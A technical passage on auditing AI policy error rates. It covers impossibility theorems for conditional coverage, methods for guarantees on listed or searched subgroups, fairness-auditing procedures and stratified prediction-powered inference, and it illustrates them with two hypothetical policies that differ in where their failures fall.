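The proof shows that a guarantee for every group of inputs also applies to groups that depend on the answers. It replaces the population with a very large pool of cases drawn from it. A sample of ordinary size from the pool will almost never contain the same case twice, so the method behaves as it did with the original population. But within the pool, the inputs of the 1% of cases with the most extreme answers can be listed. These inputs are a group that makes up 1% of the pool, so the ranges must contain even these extreme answers 90% of the time.

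A guarantee for all groups above a minimum size is so demanding because it must hold even for groups defined by a policy's failures.

### From prediction sets to failure rates

These theorems concern sets that should contain an individual answer, whereas PPI estimates a mean. For a single prompt x, the corresponding mean is the policy's probability of failing, π(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). An interval for π(x) might seem easier to obtain than a set for Y, since it does not have to predict a random outcome.

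Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for π(X), the probability that Y = 1 given the input X. The intervals must contain π(X) with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution, but only on average over new inputs. She showed that even so, if no input recurs, any such interval must also contain the outcome Y itself with probability at least 1 − α. Because Y is always 0 or 1, the interval must include 0 or 1 at least that often.

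Barber also derived the minimum average length. Suppose the policy fails with the same probability t on every prompt, with t at most 1/2 and α below 1/2. The minimum is then

$$\ell(t,\alpha)=\begin{cases} \dfrac{t}{2\alpha} & \text{if } t\le\alpha\\[2mm] 1-\dfrac{\alpha}{2t} & \text{if } t>\alpha\end{cases}$$

| True failure probability on every prompt | Minimum average length of a 95% interval, in percentage points |
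|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 3% | 30 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 10% | 75 |
| 50% | 95 |

The sample size does not appear in the formula. The company's interval for the average error rate, 2.1% to 3.9%, is 1.8 percentage points wide and would narrow with a larger audit. But an interval for the failure probability on a new prompt would stay at least 30 points wide on average, even with a million human labels and a policy that failed 3% of the time on every prompt.

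The figure of 30 comes from a comparison with another policy. Suppose this second policy never fails on 90% of prompts, and on the other 10%, scattered without any pattern, its failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 60%. Its average failure rate is also 3%, and if no prompt recurs, its audit results look the same as those of the policy that fails 3% of the time everywhere. The method must therefore give the same kind of intervals for both. To reach 95% coverage for the uneven policy, the intervals must contain the true value for at least half of the scattered 10%, so on average they must cover at least half of the range from 0% to 60%, which is 30 points.

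The minimum is smaller when the information about each case nearly determines whether the policy failed, so that π(x) is close to 0 or 1. Barber gives a method whose average interval length approaches the minimum whenever π can be learned accurately from the data. A good automatic grade could provide such information if the method treats it as part of the input. But the method must remain valid even if the grade is worthless, so it cannot assume the grade is accurate.

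Average coverage is also a weak guarantee for rare cases. A 95% interval may miss the true failure probability on 5% of prompts, and these could include all of the 1% that are high-stakes. If the company required coverage at every prompt, Vovk's argument would apply to π(x) as well. The failure probability in a tiny region could take any value without visibly affecting the data, so the interval would have to contain each value from 0% to 100% at least 95% of the time. Its average length would then be at least 95 percentage points.

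Estimating the median outcome at a given input, which is less sensitive than the mean to extreme values, does not avoid the problem. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) proves that if no input recurs, an interval that contains this median with probability 1 − α must again contain the outcome itself with at least that probability. For yes-or-no failures, the median would tell the company little in any case, since it is 0 whenever the failure probability is below one half.

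The result is worse for losses with no known upper limit. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that a valid interval for the mean loss at a new input would have to contain any given number with probability at least 1 − α. An enormous loss could be so rare that the sample never includes it, yet still change the mean by any amount. Medarametla and Candès point out that the overall mean has the same problem, a result that dates to Bahadur and Savage (1956). A company that weights failures by severity therefore needs a maximum severity before it can claim an assumption-free interval even for its average loss.

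### Why it matters whether inputs recur

Apart from the results on unlimited costs, these proofs use the fact that a sample with no repeated inputs contains only one outcome per input. Suppose there are 100 million equally common prompts. An even policy has a 3% chance of failing each time it receives any of them. A patchy policy always fails on 3 million of them and never on the rest, and the 3 million share no recognisable feature. An audit of 500 random conversations has only about a 0.1% chance of containing the same prompt twice. If no prompt repeats, about 15 of the 500 labels are failures under either policy, on prompts that seem unrelated.

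Marking the high-stakes prompts would have exposed policy B, but the patchy policy has no such marker, so the complete audit records cannot distinguish it from the even policy. The two policies are equally risky for a person who sends one random prompt. Their risks differ if someone sends the same prompt repeatedly, if an adversary searches for prompts that fail, or if the failing prompts are the high-stakes ones. If the company can recognise the high-stakes prompts in advance, they form a named group, and these theorems do not rule out a guarantee for that group.

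Repeated prompts do provide information. When two audited conversations start from the same prompt, the even policy fails on both with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, while the patchy policy does so with probability 3%. Double failures are therefore 33 times as common under the patchy policy. How many repeats a sample contains depends on the number of prompts in use, M, and the number of labels, n, since a sample has about n²/(2M) pairs that share a prompt. For n = 500:

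| Number of equally common prompts, M | Expected pairs with the same prompt | Expected double failures, even policy | Expected double failures, patchy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 250,000 | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.015 |

Lee and Barber turned this dependence into a theorem. They define the effective support size, M_γ, as the smallest number of distinct inputs that together account for a share 1 − γ of all cases. Let σ²_β be the β-quantile across inputs of the variance of the outcome, which for a policy that always fails 3% of the time is 0.03 × 0.97. For any β above 0 and any γ above α + β, a valid interval for the mean outcome at a new input must satisfy

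$$E[\text{length}] \;\ge\; \tfrac13\,\sigma_\beta^2\,(\gamma-\alpha-\beta)^{1.5}\,\min\left\{\frac{M_\gamma^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},\,1\right\}$$

Intervals can become narrow, at the rate M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}, if the effective support size M is much smaller than n², but the minimum interval length does not shrink as the sample grows if M is much larger than n². For the company's 500 labels, the dividing line is around 250,000 prompts, so narrow intervals are possible in principle even when there are more prompts than labels and the audit has never seen most of them.

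The theorem is more informative about this dividing line than about actual widths. For a 3% failure rate with no repeats, its lower bound on the width is only about 0.9 percentage points, compared with Barber's 30. Lee and Barber also give a method that achieves the rate when its initial guesses are good. It starts from any guess at the failure probabilities, which could come from a company's automatic grader. It then uses repeated prompts to measure how wrong the guess is and widens the interval to match, so a poor guess makes the result less precise but not invalid, as with PPI. But the constants in the formula are so large that with 500 labels a 95% interval would always run from 0% to 100%. Lee and Barber leave a practical version to future work.

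More unlabelled data would not change the lower bound. Lee and Barber show that it stays the same even if the user knows exactly how often each input occurs, because the uncertainty is about the outcomes. PPI can use the company's 100,000 logged conversations to narrow the interval for the average, but they don't supply the missing information about outcomes for individual prompts.

Unlike a doctor with one outcome per patient, an evaluator of an AI system can create repeats. The company could run the policy twice on each of 250 random prompts and have people label all 500 outputs. On average, the even policy would fail both times on about 0.2 prompts and the patchy policy on about 7.5. This would reveal whether failures are concentrated on certain prompts, but not which untested prompts fail, unless the failing ones have something in common.

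### What remains possible

The theorems apply to guarantees that must hold for every input, or for every sufficiently large group, under every distribution. Relaxing any of these requirements can make useful guarantees possible.

The simplest choice is to fix a list of groups before looking at the data. Vovk proved that conformal prediction keeps its guarantee within each category if it compares a new case only with held-out cases from the same category. When he treated legitimate email and spam as separate categories, the average miss rate rose from 3.6% to 5.1% for legitimate email and fell from 9.1% to 5.2% for spam. He suggests keeping at least about 100 cases in a typical category.

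A company can also require coverage on a limited but possibly infinite family of groups, such as every group defined by a cutoff on some weighted score of a prompt's features. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a family is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For cutoffs on weighted scores of d features, this is d + 1. They prove two results:

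- If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2 (in a slightly stricter sense that holds for this family), the lower bound for arbitrary groups applies again. The proof needs a guarantee that also covers samples whose order does not matter but whose cases may be dependent.
- If the VC dimension is much smaller than δn/(log n)², a modified conformal method gives ranges nearly as short as the same construction would give if one knew the distribution.

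With 500 labels, the negative result applies if the company describes each prompt by at least 1,001 numerical features and wants coverage for every possible cutoff. The positive result requires far more data than the company has. For groups with a mass of 1%, δn/(log n)² reaches 1 only at about 8,000 labels. The theorem contains unspecified constants, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many labels are needed. Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute the ranges efficiently for large families.

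A method can also assume that similar prompts have similar failure probabilities, which makes labels on nearby prompts informative. Lee and Barber cite the standard rate for this approach. If a prompt has d features and the failure probability cannot change faster than a known limit as the features change, the interval's length can shrink in proportion to n^{−1/(2+d)}, where n is the number of labels. Halving the length takes 8 times as many labels with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten. The user also has to know how smooth the failure probability is, since no method can reach the best rate for smoother functions while staying valid for rougher ones. A policy that answers correctly for one drug and dangerously for another with a similar name would violate the assumption.

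Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a target between average coverage and coverage at every input. They treat the miss rate as a function α(x) of the input and limit its L^k norm:

$$\|\alpha\|_k = \big(E[\alpha(X)^k]\big)^{1/k}$$

With k = 1 this is the ordinary average. Larger values of k give more weight to inputs with high miss rates. The same calculation for failure rates separates the two policies that had identical averages:

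| | Policy A (3% everywhere) | Policy B (100% on high-stakes prompts, 2.02% elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 3% | 3% |
| k = 2 | 3% | 10.2% |
| k = 4 | 3% | 31.6% |

A limit on the norm also restricts how many inputs can have a high miss rate. If the average miss rate is at most 10%, the sets could miss every time on up to 10% of inputs. Limiting the L² norm to 10% lowers that maximum to 1%, and at most 4% of inputs can then have a miss rate of 50% or more.

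Controlling the norm of α(x) itself would run into the problem of unrepeated inputs again, because an even miss rate and a patchy one have different norms but can produce the same data. Lee and Ren therefore control a weighted average of the miss rate, for example over inputs close to a given one. The user chooses a collection of weightings, and Lee and Ren take the norm across that collection, so the averaged miss rate is small for most weightings but not necessarily for all. Earlier targets correspond to particular weightings. Weighting inputs equally within a group and giving no weight to those outside it yields that group's miss rate, and putting all the weight on one input yields the conditional coverage that Vovk showed to be unattainable.

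Lee and Ren report that their method controls the chosen norm exactly, at any sample size and for any distribution. In their experiments on simulated data and abalone measurements, it also kept miss rates at individual inputs low. Where ordinary conformal prediction already had even coverage, its prediction sets and those from the new method were about the same size. But the guarantee is for prediction sets rather than failure rates, and averaging over neighbouring inputs can dilute a small cluster of misses. An L² limit of 10% would still allow complete failure on 1% of neighbourhoods, and these could be the high-stakes ones.

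## Guarantees for groups that can be named or searched

The impossibility theorems rule out a useful guarantee for every group, but an evaluator can still get one for a restricted family of groups. The family may be a short list, all combinations of a few attributes, or every group that a certain type of rule can define. A larger family covers more of the groups where failures might be concentrated, but requires more labels, more computation, or both. Policy B fails on every high-stakes prompt, so an evaluator can test each method by checking whether its family includes the high-stakes slice and whether its audit finds that slice.

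### A fixed list of slices

When the company splits the permitted 5% error among separate slice intervals, the intervals widen only slowly as the number of slices grows. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups that a European fairness audit might have to consider, by combining three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Splitting the error among 2,592 intervals raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 4.27, which makes each interval about 2.2 times as wide.

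The harder problem is the number of labels in each group. Spread over 2,592 groups, 500 labels would leave most groups with none. The high-stakes slice has about five labels, and exact binomial intervals show what these can establish:

| Number of slices on the list | Lower limit on the error rate after five failures in five | Upper limit after no failures in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
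| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 2,592 | 10% | 90% |

Five failures in five prompts would be enough to identify policy B even on the longest list, since the lower limit is still far above the 3% average. Policy A, which fails on 3% of prompts of every kind, would most likely show no failures in the slice. But that result is also compatible with an error rate of 50%, so a sample this small cannot show that a slice is good.

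Himmelreich and colleagues therefore distinguish two tests. An "optimist" presumes that the model performs well enough in every group and looks for evidence that it doesn't. A "pessimist" presumes the opposite and passes the model only if the lower confidence limit on its accuracy exceeds a threshold in every group. The pessimist's test suits high-stakes prompts better, but Himmelreich and colleagues sketch a formula for it that uses the normal approximation. If the model answers all five prompts in a group correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the lower limit is 100%, so the group would pass at any threshold below 100%, even though the exact one-sided 95% lower limit is only 55%.

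### Overlapping groups and weighted averages

Vovk's method of comparing new cases only with held-out cases in the same category requires categories that do not overlap. A prompt can be medical, written in Spanish and high-stakes at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend conformal prediction to overlapping groups by rewriting the requirement of coverage at every input. A prediction set C(X) has exact coverage 1 − α at every input if and only if

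$$E\big[w(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=0\quad\text{for every function } w$$

Each function w weights the inputs, much as in Lee and Ren's method. Setting w to 1 everywhere requires only average coverage, while setting it to 1 inside a slice and 0 outside requires coverage within that slice. Gibbs and colleagues replace "every function" with a class the user chooses, such as all weighted sums of the indicators of listed groups.

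Ordinary conformal prediction uses the same error cutoff for every input, while their method lets the cutoff vary with the input. In a simulation with one feature, the groups were the 55 overlapping intervals with endpoints at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 5. The ordinary method gave prediction ranges of the same width everywhere, which were too narrow in some groups and too wide in others. Their method gave wider ranges where the data were noisier and reached the target coverage in every group.

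The guarantee holds at any sample size and for any distribution. A randomised version gives exactly 1 − α coverage in each listed group. Without randomisation, coverage is at least 1 − α, and the excess is at most

$$\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\times\text{mass of the group}}$$

With ten groups, 500 held-out cases and a slice containing 4% of the prompts, this limit is 0.5, which is too loose to show whether the sets are needlessly wide. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 25,000 held-out cases.

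The class can also contain weightings that are not groups. If it includes the severity of each prompt, the sets keep their coverage when prompts are weighted by severity. With a severity of 100 for high-stakes prompts and 1 for the rest, high-stakes prompts would make up half of the weighted population, so 95% coverage would limit their miss rate to about 10%. For classes too rich for exact coverage, Gibbs and colleagues instead estimate the coverage achieved under each weighting.

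For policy B, the company would have to include the high-stakes indicator in the class, and it would still need enough labels in that slice. Conformal prediction using only that slice needs at least 19 held-out cases before a 95% set can exclude either outcome. With five cases, it would have to return both "failed" and "did not fail" every time.

### Correcting the grader on every listed group

Gibbs and colleagues note that computer scientists call a target of this kind multi-accuracy. The same idea applies to error rates and leads to a generalisation of PPI. The derivation below starts from the definitions and does not come from their paper.

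PPI adds one constant, the rectifier, to every automatic grade f, so that the corrected grades have no average error over the whole population. A multiaccurate correction g(X) may differ between prompts, and it satisfies

$$E\big[\mathbf 1\{X\in G\}\,(Y-f-g(X))\big]=0\quad\text{for every listed group } G$$

Dividing by the group's mass gives E[Y | G] = E[f + g | G], so the average corrected grade in each listed group equals its true error rate. Plain PPI is the case where the only listed group is the whole population. The company can estimate g by regressing the audit differences Y − f on the group indicators by least squares. This makes the average remaining difference zero on every listed group in the audit. If the groups do not overlap, this is the same as applying PPI separately in each one, so the estimate for a small group depends on that group's few labels.

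Suppose that all the high-stakes prompts are medical and make up a quarter of the medical questions. For policy B, the expected estimates depend on which groups the company lists:

| Part of the data | True error rate | Overall rectifier | Medical questions listed | High-stakes prompts listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes (1%) | 100% | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| Other medical (3%) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 27% | 2.0% |
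| Not medical (96%) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| All medical (4%) | 26.5% | 2.5% | 26.5% | 26.5% |

Listing medical questions corrects the rate for that group but spreads the high-stakes failures evenly across it. The company would still see an alarming rate of 26.5% and might look more closely. If the list contained only prompt languages, and high-stakes prompts were equally common in each, the correction would be one point everywhere, as with plain PPI.

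### One audit for many groups

Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee averages over repeated draws of the held-out cases. An auditor often wants to examine one finished system and make statements about many groups that are all true together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give a method for this that needs only the system's outputs and correct labels for a random sample. For each group G, it estimates the disparity

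$$\epsilon(G)=E[L\mid G]-\theta$$

where L is any measure of performance, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and θ is a target, such as the average error rate.

The method uses the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing cases from the existing sample with replacement. For each resample, the auditor records the largest change in any group's estimate from its original value. A high percentile of these maxima, such as the 95th, would serve as the margin of error for all groups at once. Because the estimates for overlapping groups move together, this margin can be smaller than one obtained by dividing the permitted chance of error among the groups.

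This simple version fails when the family includes small groups. The estimate for a group with two or three cases can jump by tens of percentage points, so the smallest groups determine nearly every maximum. The bootstrap then estimates the percentile unreliably, and even a correct percentile would give the large groups the same wide margin as the small ones.

Cherian and Candès first multiply each movement by the square of the group's share of the data (strictly, by its share in the original sample times its share in the new one). This stabilises the maximum, but undoing the multiplication afterwards gives a margin of t\*/p̂², where t\* is the bootstrap percentile and p̂ is the group's share. A slice with 1% of the data would have a margin 2,500 times that of a slice with 50%. They therefore also divide by a scaling factor before taking the maximum. With their recommended setting, the margin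 becomes

$$t^*\,\hat\sigma_L\,\frac{\max(\hat p,\,p_*)^{3/2}}{\hat p^{\,2}}$$

where σ̂_L is the standard deviation of L over the whole sample and p\* is a minimum share, which they set at 1%. Above that minimum the margin is proportional to 1/√p̂, as in an ordinary confidence interval, so the 1% slice has about seven times the margin of the 50% slice. Below it the margin grows much faster. Halving a slice from 1% to 0.5% multiplies its margin by four. The price of rescaling is a wider margin for the very largest groups.

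The first test of the method used simulated data, with 4,000 cases and conformal prediction ranges designed to cover the true value 90% of the time on average. The groups were all 1,275 intervals of the input with endpoints at multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 5. The audit certified with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. Actual coverage may be much higher than these lower limits. In an example with 400 cases, the audit gave a limit of 81.1% for an interval whose true coverage was 92.4%.

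The theorem behind these bounds requires a bounded L and a family of finite VC dimension, and it holds only in the limit of large samples. Cherian and Candès call the shortfall in small samples minimal, but it matters at the size of the company's audit. In 200 simulated trials at each sample size, rescaled bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 84.5% of trials with 400 cases and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. But in one experiment with 400 cases, rescaling raised the share of intervals that the audit could correctly certify from 15% to 43%.

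Their second application concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had compared the tool's errors by race. Cherian and Candès used ProPublica's data on 6,781 people to examine groups formed by combinations of race, sex and age. They give the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend, was more than five percentage points above the average.

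Here they controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, at 10%. This guarantee is weaker than simultaneous validity, but they reasoned that a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. The audit flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, including the younger African-American defendants, so race alone did not describe the disparity. A separate test checked for groups whose high-risk labels were correct less often than average. It flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

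The proof of the 10% guarantee assumes that the average rate is known in advance, but the COMPAS audit had to estimate it from the same data. Cherian and Candès expect the guarantee to still hold when the rate is estimated. In their simulations on census data, which included two tasks that broke the assumptions, the false discovery rate stayed well below 10%.

If the high-stakes slice is on the list and the audit includes five of its prompts, policy B's estimated error rate on it would be 97 points above the average, which would be easy to detect. The company could flag slices this way at a 10% false discovery rate and then collect more labels from them. Certifying the slice for policy A would again need many more than five labels.

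Cherian and Candès's audit uses only labelled cases, but their theorem suggests a way to add automatic grades. This step is also a derivation. If L = Y − f and θ = 0, the audit bounds the grader's average error in every group at once. The company knows each group's average automatic grade over its 100,000 logged conversations, and adding that average to the group's bounds gives limits on all the groups' error rates at once. In the running example, the standard deviation of L falls from 0.17 to 0.10, which would narrow the limits by about 40%.

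### The worst subpopulation of a given size

An evaluator who doesn't want to list groups can use the worst-case measure of Li and colleagues. If μ(Z) is the average error rate for prompts with attributes Z, the worst error rate among subpopulations with at least a share α of the data is

$$W_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\right\}$$

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. The minimum occurs when η is the error rate that marks off the worst α share. For policy B, with Z recording whether a prompt is high-stakes and α = 5%, η is 2.02% and W is 0.01 × 0.9798/0.05 + 0.0202, or 21.6% as before.

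An evaluator who finds it hard to choose α can instead set the highest acceptable error rate and compute the smallest α at which the model meets it. Li and colleagues call this α a certificate of robustness. With a limit of 10%, policy B's certificate is 12.3%, so every subpopulation that is defined by stakes and contains at least 12.3% of prompts has an error rate of at most 10%. The 3% average alone would have guaranteed this only for subpopulations with at least 30% of prompts.

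The difficulty in estimating W is that the data show individual errors, while μ(Z) is a rate. Li and colleagues divide the labelled data into parts and, for each part in turn:

1. They train a model μ̂(Z) on the other parts to predict the error rate from the attributes.
2. They compute the tail average of these predictions on the part left out.
3. They add a correction, the average of τ̂(Z) × (error − μ̂(Z)), where τ̂ is 1/α for prompts in the predicted worst α share and 0 elsewhere.

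The final estimate averages the results over the parts. The method is structured like PPI, with predictions in place of automatic grades and a rectifier computed only within the predicted worst group. The cutoff for that group can come from unlabelled data.

The correction fixes errors in the predicted rates, but it can't fully make up for choosing the wrong group. If the company trained μ̂ on automatic grades, the predicted worst 1% for policy B would consist of ordinary prompts, because the grader flags nothing in the high-stakes slice. The correction would then give the true error rate of those prompts, 2.02%, which is below the overall average. Training μ̂ on human labels avoids this problem, but μ̂ would have to learn the pattern from about five high-stakes failures.

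Li and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples if μ̂ approaches the true rates fast enough and the rates vary smoothly around the cutoff. An attribute with only two values, such as high-stakes or not, violates the second condition. They also give finite-sample error bounds proportional to 1/α. At α = 1%, a sampling error of about 1/√500, or 4.5 points, becomes 450 points, so these bounds are too loose to be useful for a 1% subpopulation in the company's audit.

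The result also depends on which attributes go into Z. If Z were the length of the prompt, and high-stakes prompts had the same distribution of lengths as others, μ(Z) would be 3% at every length and the worst-case error rate for policy B would be 3% at every α. Examining attributes separately can also mislead. Li and colleagues found that the errors of a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. Z can include many attributes, or a description of the prompt in ordinary language, but a richer Z makes μ harder to learn.

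### Searching a rich family for a bad group

If the list of groups is short, the company can check every one. With 30 yes-or-no features, it can define about 200 trillion groups by requiring, forbidding or ignoring each feature, so it needs an algorithm to search them. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule in a given class that predicts labels nearly as well as the best rule in that class, even if no rule is perfect.

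A group with an unusual error rate also provides a rule for predicting errors. For policy B, predicting that it never fails is right for 97% of prompts, and predicting that it fails only on high-stakes prompts is right for 98%. An algorithm for finding better predictors can therefore be used to find groups with high error rates, and vice versa. The formal theorem covers yes-or-no decisions that divide the population evenly.

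Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in a reasonable time in every case, even for simple families of groups such as those defined by combinations of features or cutoffs on weighted scores. This obstacle remains even when the auditor has unlimited labeled data. However, it is a worst-case result, and Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. They used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

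If such a heuristic finds a bad group, the auditor can check it. If it finds none, a bad group may still exist. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, looked for cases where a search could carry a guarantee. They assumed normally distributed features and groups defined by a cutoff on a weighted score:

- If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, an efficient algorithm can find the worst group to any chosen accuracy.
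- If the boundary can lie anywhere, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful answer, provided a problem that cryptographers rely on is as hard as they believe. Even deciding whether a bad group exists is then too hard.

A boundary through the centre of a normal distribution always divides the population in half, so the efficient algorithm covers only groups that contain 50% of the data. The negative result applies to a 1% slice like policy B's.

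These searches also weight the disparity by group size, and policy B can pass a test that does this. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this weighting leaves very small groups without protection and discourages collecting data on neglected groups. A 70-point gap counts as 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data and as 0.14 if it makes up 20%, so a company that added cases from the group could go from passing to failing even if its model stayed the same.

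Even with the weighting, a guaranteed search needs many labels. Kearns and colleagues bound the sampling error of the weighted disparity for all groups in a family at once. Their bound is of order √(d log n/n), where n is the number of labels and d is the family's VC dimension, which is 31 for weighted scores of 30 features. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to policy B's weighted disparity of 0.0097 when n reaches about five million. A search might well find B's slice with far fewer labels, but this theorem would not guarantee it.

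### Testing a group found in the data

When a search finds a suspicious group, the company must decide whether the group is really bad or only looks bad in this sample. Suppose the audit of policy A has 25 slices with 20 labels each, and the true error rate is 3% in every slice. At least one slice would still show an error rate of 10% or more in 96% of such audits, and 15% or more in 41%. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) calls this the winner's curse. An ordinary confidence interval for the selected slice ignores the selection, so it contains the true error rate less often than its stated confidence level.

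León and Anderson study clinical trials, where researchers look for patients whom a treatment harms. Their basic method fixes the candidate groups before anyone examines the outcomes. For example, two measurements with four cutoffs each define at most 136 groups. The method repeatedly perturbs the estimates for all the groups together, selects a group each time, and measures how much the selected group's estimate tends to exceed its true value. It then subtracts this excess and widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the selection. In their simulations, this reduced the bias and improved coverage.

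A simpler remedy is to search for groups using one part of the labels and test those groups on the rest. Cherian and Candès suggest this for unlimited families of groups, for instance by fitting a decision tree on the first part and treating each branch as a group. The split allows any search method, but labels used in the search can't be used in the test.

Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, recover some of that loss. Their method starts with the whole population and repeatedly shrinks the region under consideration:

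1. The analyst decides which part to remove next, using only labels from outside the current region.
2. The labels in the removed part become visible, and the analyst can use them to improve the next decision.
3. At any stage, the analyst can test whether the average outcome in the remaining region exceeds a chosen cutoff, spending part of the permitted error.

The labels inside the region were not used to choose it, so they remain a random sample from it. If an early test fails, the thresholds for later tests account for that failure. For yes-or-no outcomes, the chance of reporting a region whose true average is at or below the cutoff is at most α at any sample size, whatever learning method the analyst uses. In a simulated trial with 1,500 people, the regions found by chiseling scored up to 38% higher than the best from data splitting on a measure that combines a region's size and average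 benefit.

For policy B and a 10% cutoff, the search might start with 250 visible labels, including two high-stakes failures, and narrow the region to medical questions. Suppose this region contains ten hidden labels, three of which are failures, all high-stakes. If the true error rate were 10%, three or more failures in ten would occur 7% of the time, so the test would not reject. An analyst who had split the data once would have to stop there. Chiseling can narrow the region further to high-stakes medical questions and test the three remaining labels. At a 10% error rate, the probability that all three are failures is 0.1%, so the method would report this slice even if the first test had used half of the 5% significance level.

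The search still needs a feature that distinguishes the high-stakes prompts and enough visible failures to lead it there. Automatic grades could set the initial search direction, since grades from conversations outside the audit do not reveal the hidden labels. For policy B, they would misdirect the search, because the grader flags errors only on ordinary prompts. If the method then reported no region, the company could not conclude that every slice was below 10%, because the guarantee limits false discoveries but does not cover groups that the search missed.

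## Stratified estimators: theory, simulation and replay

A company that already knows which slice of its data is high-stakes can sample that slice separately and give it its own rectifier. Stratified PPI builds this into the audit, because the evaluator decides in advance how many outputs people will label in each part of the data. But it is designed to make the overall average more precise, and the allocation that does this best can leave a small slice with almost no human labels.

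### How StratPPI works

Fisch and colleagues developed their version, StratPPI, for graders whose accuracy varies with the type of question. A grader may judge answers to factual questions well and answers to open-ended ones poorly, and a single rectifier averages over that difference. StratPPI has four steps:

1. The evaluator divides all prompts into K strata before drawing the audit, and finds each stratum's mass w_k from the unlabelled data.
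2. From each stratum, the evaluator draws a fixed number of outputs, n_k, for human labelling and a larger number, N_k, for automatic grading only.
3. Within each stratum, the evaluator computes a PPI++ estimate with its own rectifier and its own weight λ_k on the grades.
4. The evaluator multiplies each stratum's estimate by its mass and adds the results.

For an error rate, the estimate and its variance are

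$$\hat\theta=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\Big[\lambda_k \bar f_{k,\text{all}}+\overline{(Y-\lambda_k f)}_{k,\text{audit}}\Big],\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2\left(\frac{\lambda_k^2\,\sigma^2_{f,k}}{N_k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{k}}{n_k}\right)$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the residual, Y − λ_k f, within stratum k. The best λ_k has the same form as in PPI++, with the covariance and variance taken inside the stratum. The estimate can therefore rely fully on the grader in one stratum and ignore it in another.

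The theorem behind the method guarantees that, in large samples, the interval contains the overall mean with the stated probability, however poor the grader is. It assumes that the number of strata stays fixed as the sample grows and that every stratum receives a positive share of the labels. The guarantee does not cover individual strata. Their estimates are by-products of step 3, and the number of labels in a stratum limits how reliable an interval around its estimate can be.

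### Why stratifying cannot hurt in large samples

In proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the labels equals its share of the prompts. Fisch and colleagues prove that with proportional allocation and the same λ in every stratum, StratPPI's large-sample variance is never higher than that of PPI++. The proof splits the variance of the residual into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda f)=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2}_{\text{within strata}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(\text{mean residual in } k-\text{overall mean residual})^2}_{\text{between strata}}$$

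The variance of a simple random audit includes variation both within and between strata, because chance determines how many labels come from each stratum. A stratified audit fixes those numbers, so only the variation within strata remains. The same reasoning applies to the automatic grades. The two methods have equal variance only if the average human label and the average grade are each the same in every stratum.

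Policies A and B are the two extremes. Suppose the company puts high-stakes prompts in one stratum and all other prompts in another, then labels five high-stakes prompts and 495 others. Under policy A, the error rate is 3% and the flag rate 2% in both strata, so stratifying gains nothing and the interval stays at about ±0.88 points. Under policy B, the residual is 1 for every high-stakes prompt and 0 for every other prompt. All its variance lies between the strata, so the interval shrinks to ±0.09 points. The audit also correctly estimates the error rate on high-stakes prompts at 100%.

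The interval for B looks narrower than five labels can justify. A policy that fails on 80% of high-stakes prompts and otherwise behaves like B would have an average error rate of 2.8%. In about a third of audits, all five high-stakes labels would be failures, and the formula would report 3.0% ± 0.09, which excludes the true average. The proposition compares large-sample variances, so it does not rule out this error when a stratum has so few labels.

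### Where extra labels reduce the variance most

Proportional allocation is safe, but it is usually not the most precise choice. One more label in stratum k reduces the variance by about w_k²σ_k²/n_k². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there lowers the total. At the minimum the reductions are equal, which gives

$$n_k^*=n\,\frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j}$$

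A stratum should thus receive labels in proportion to its mass times the standard deviation of its residual. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

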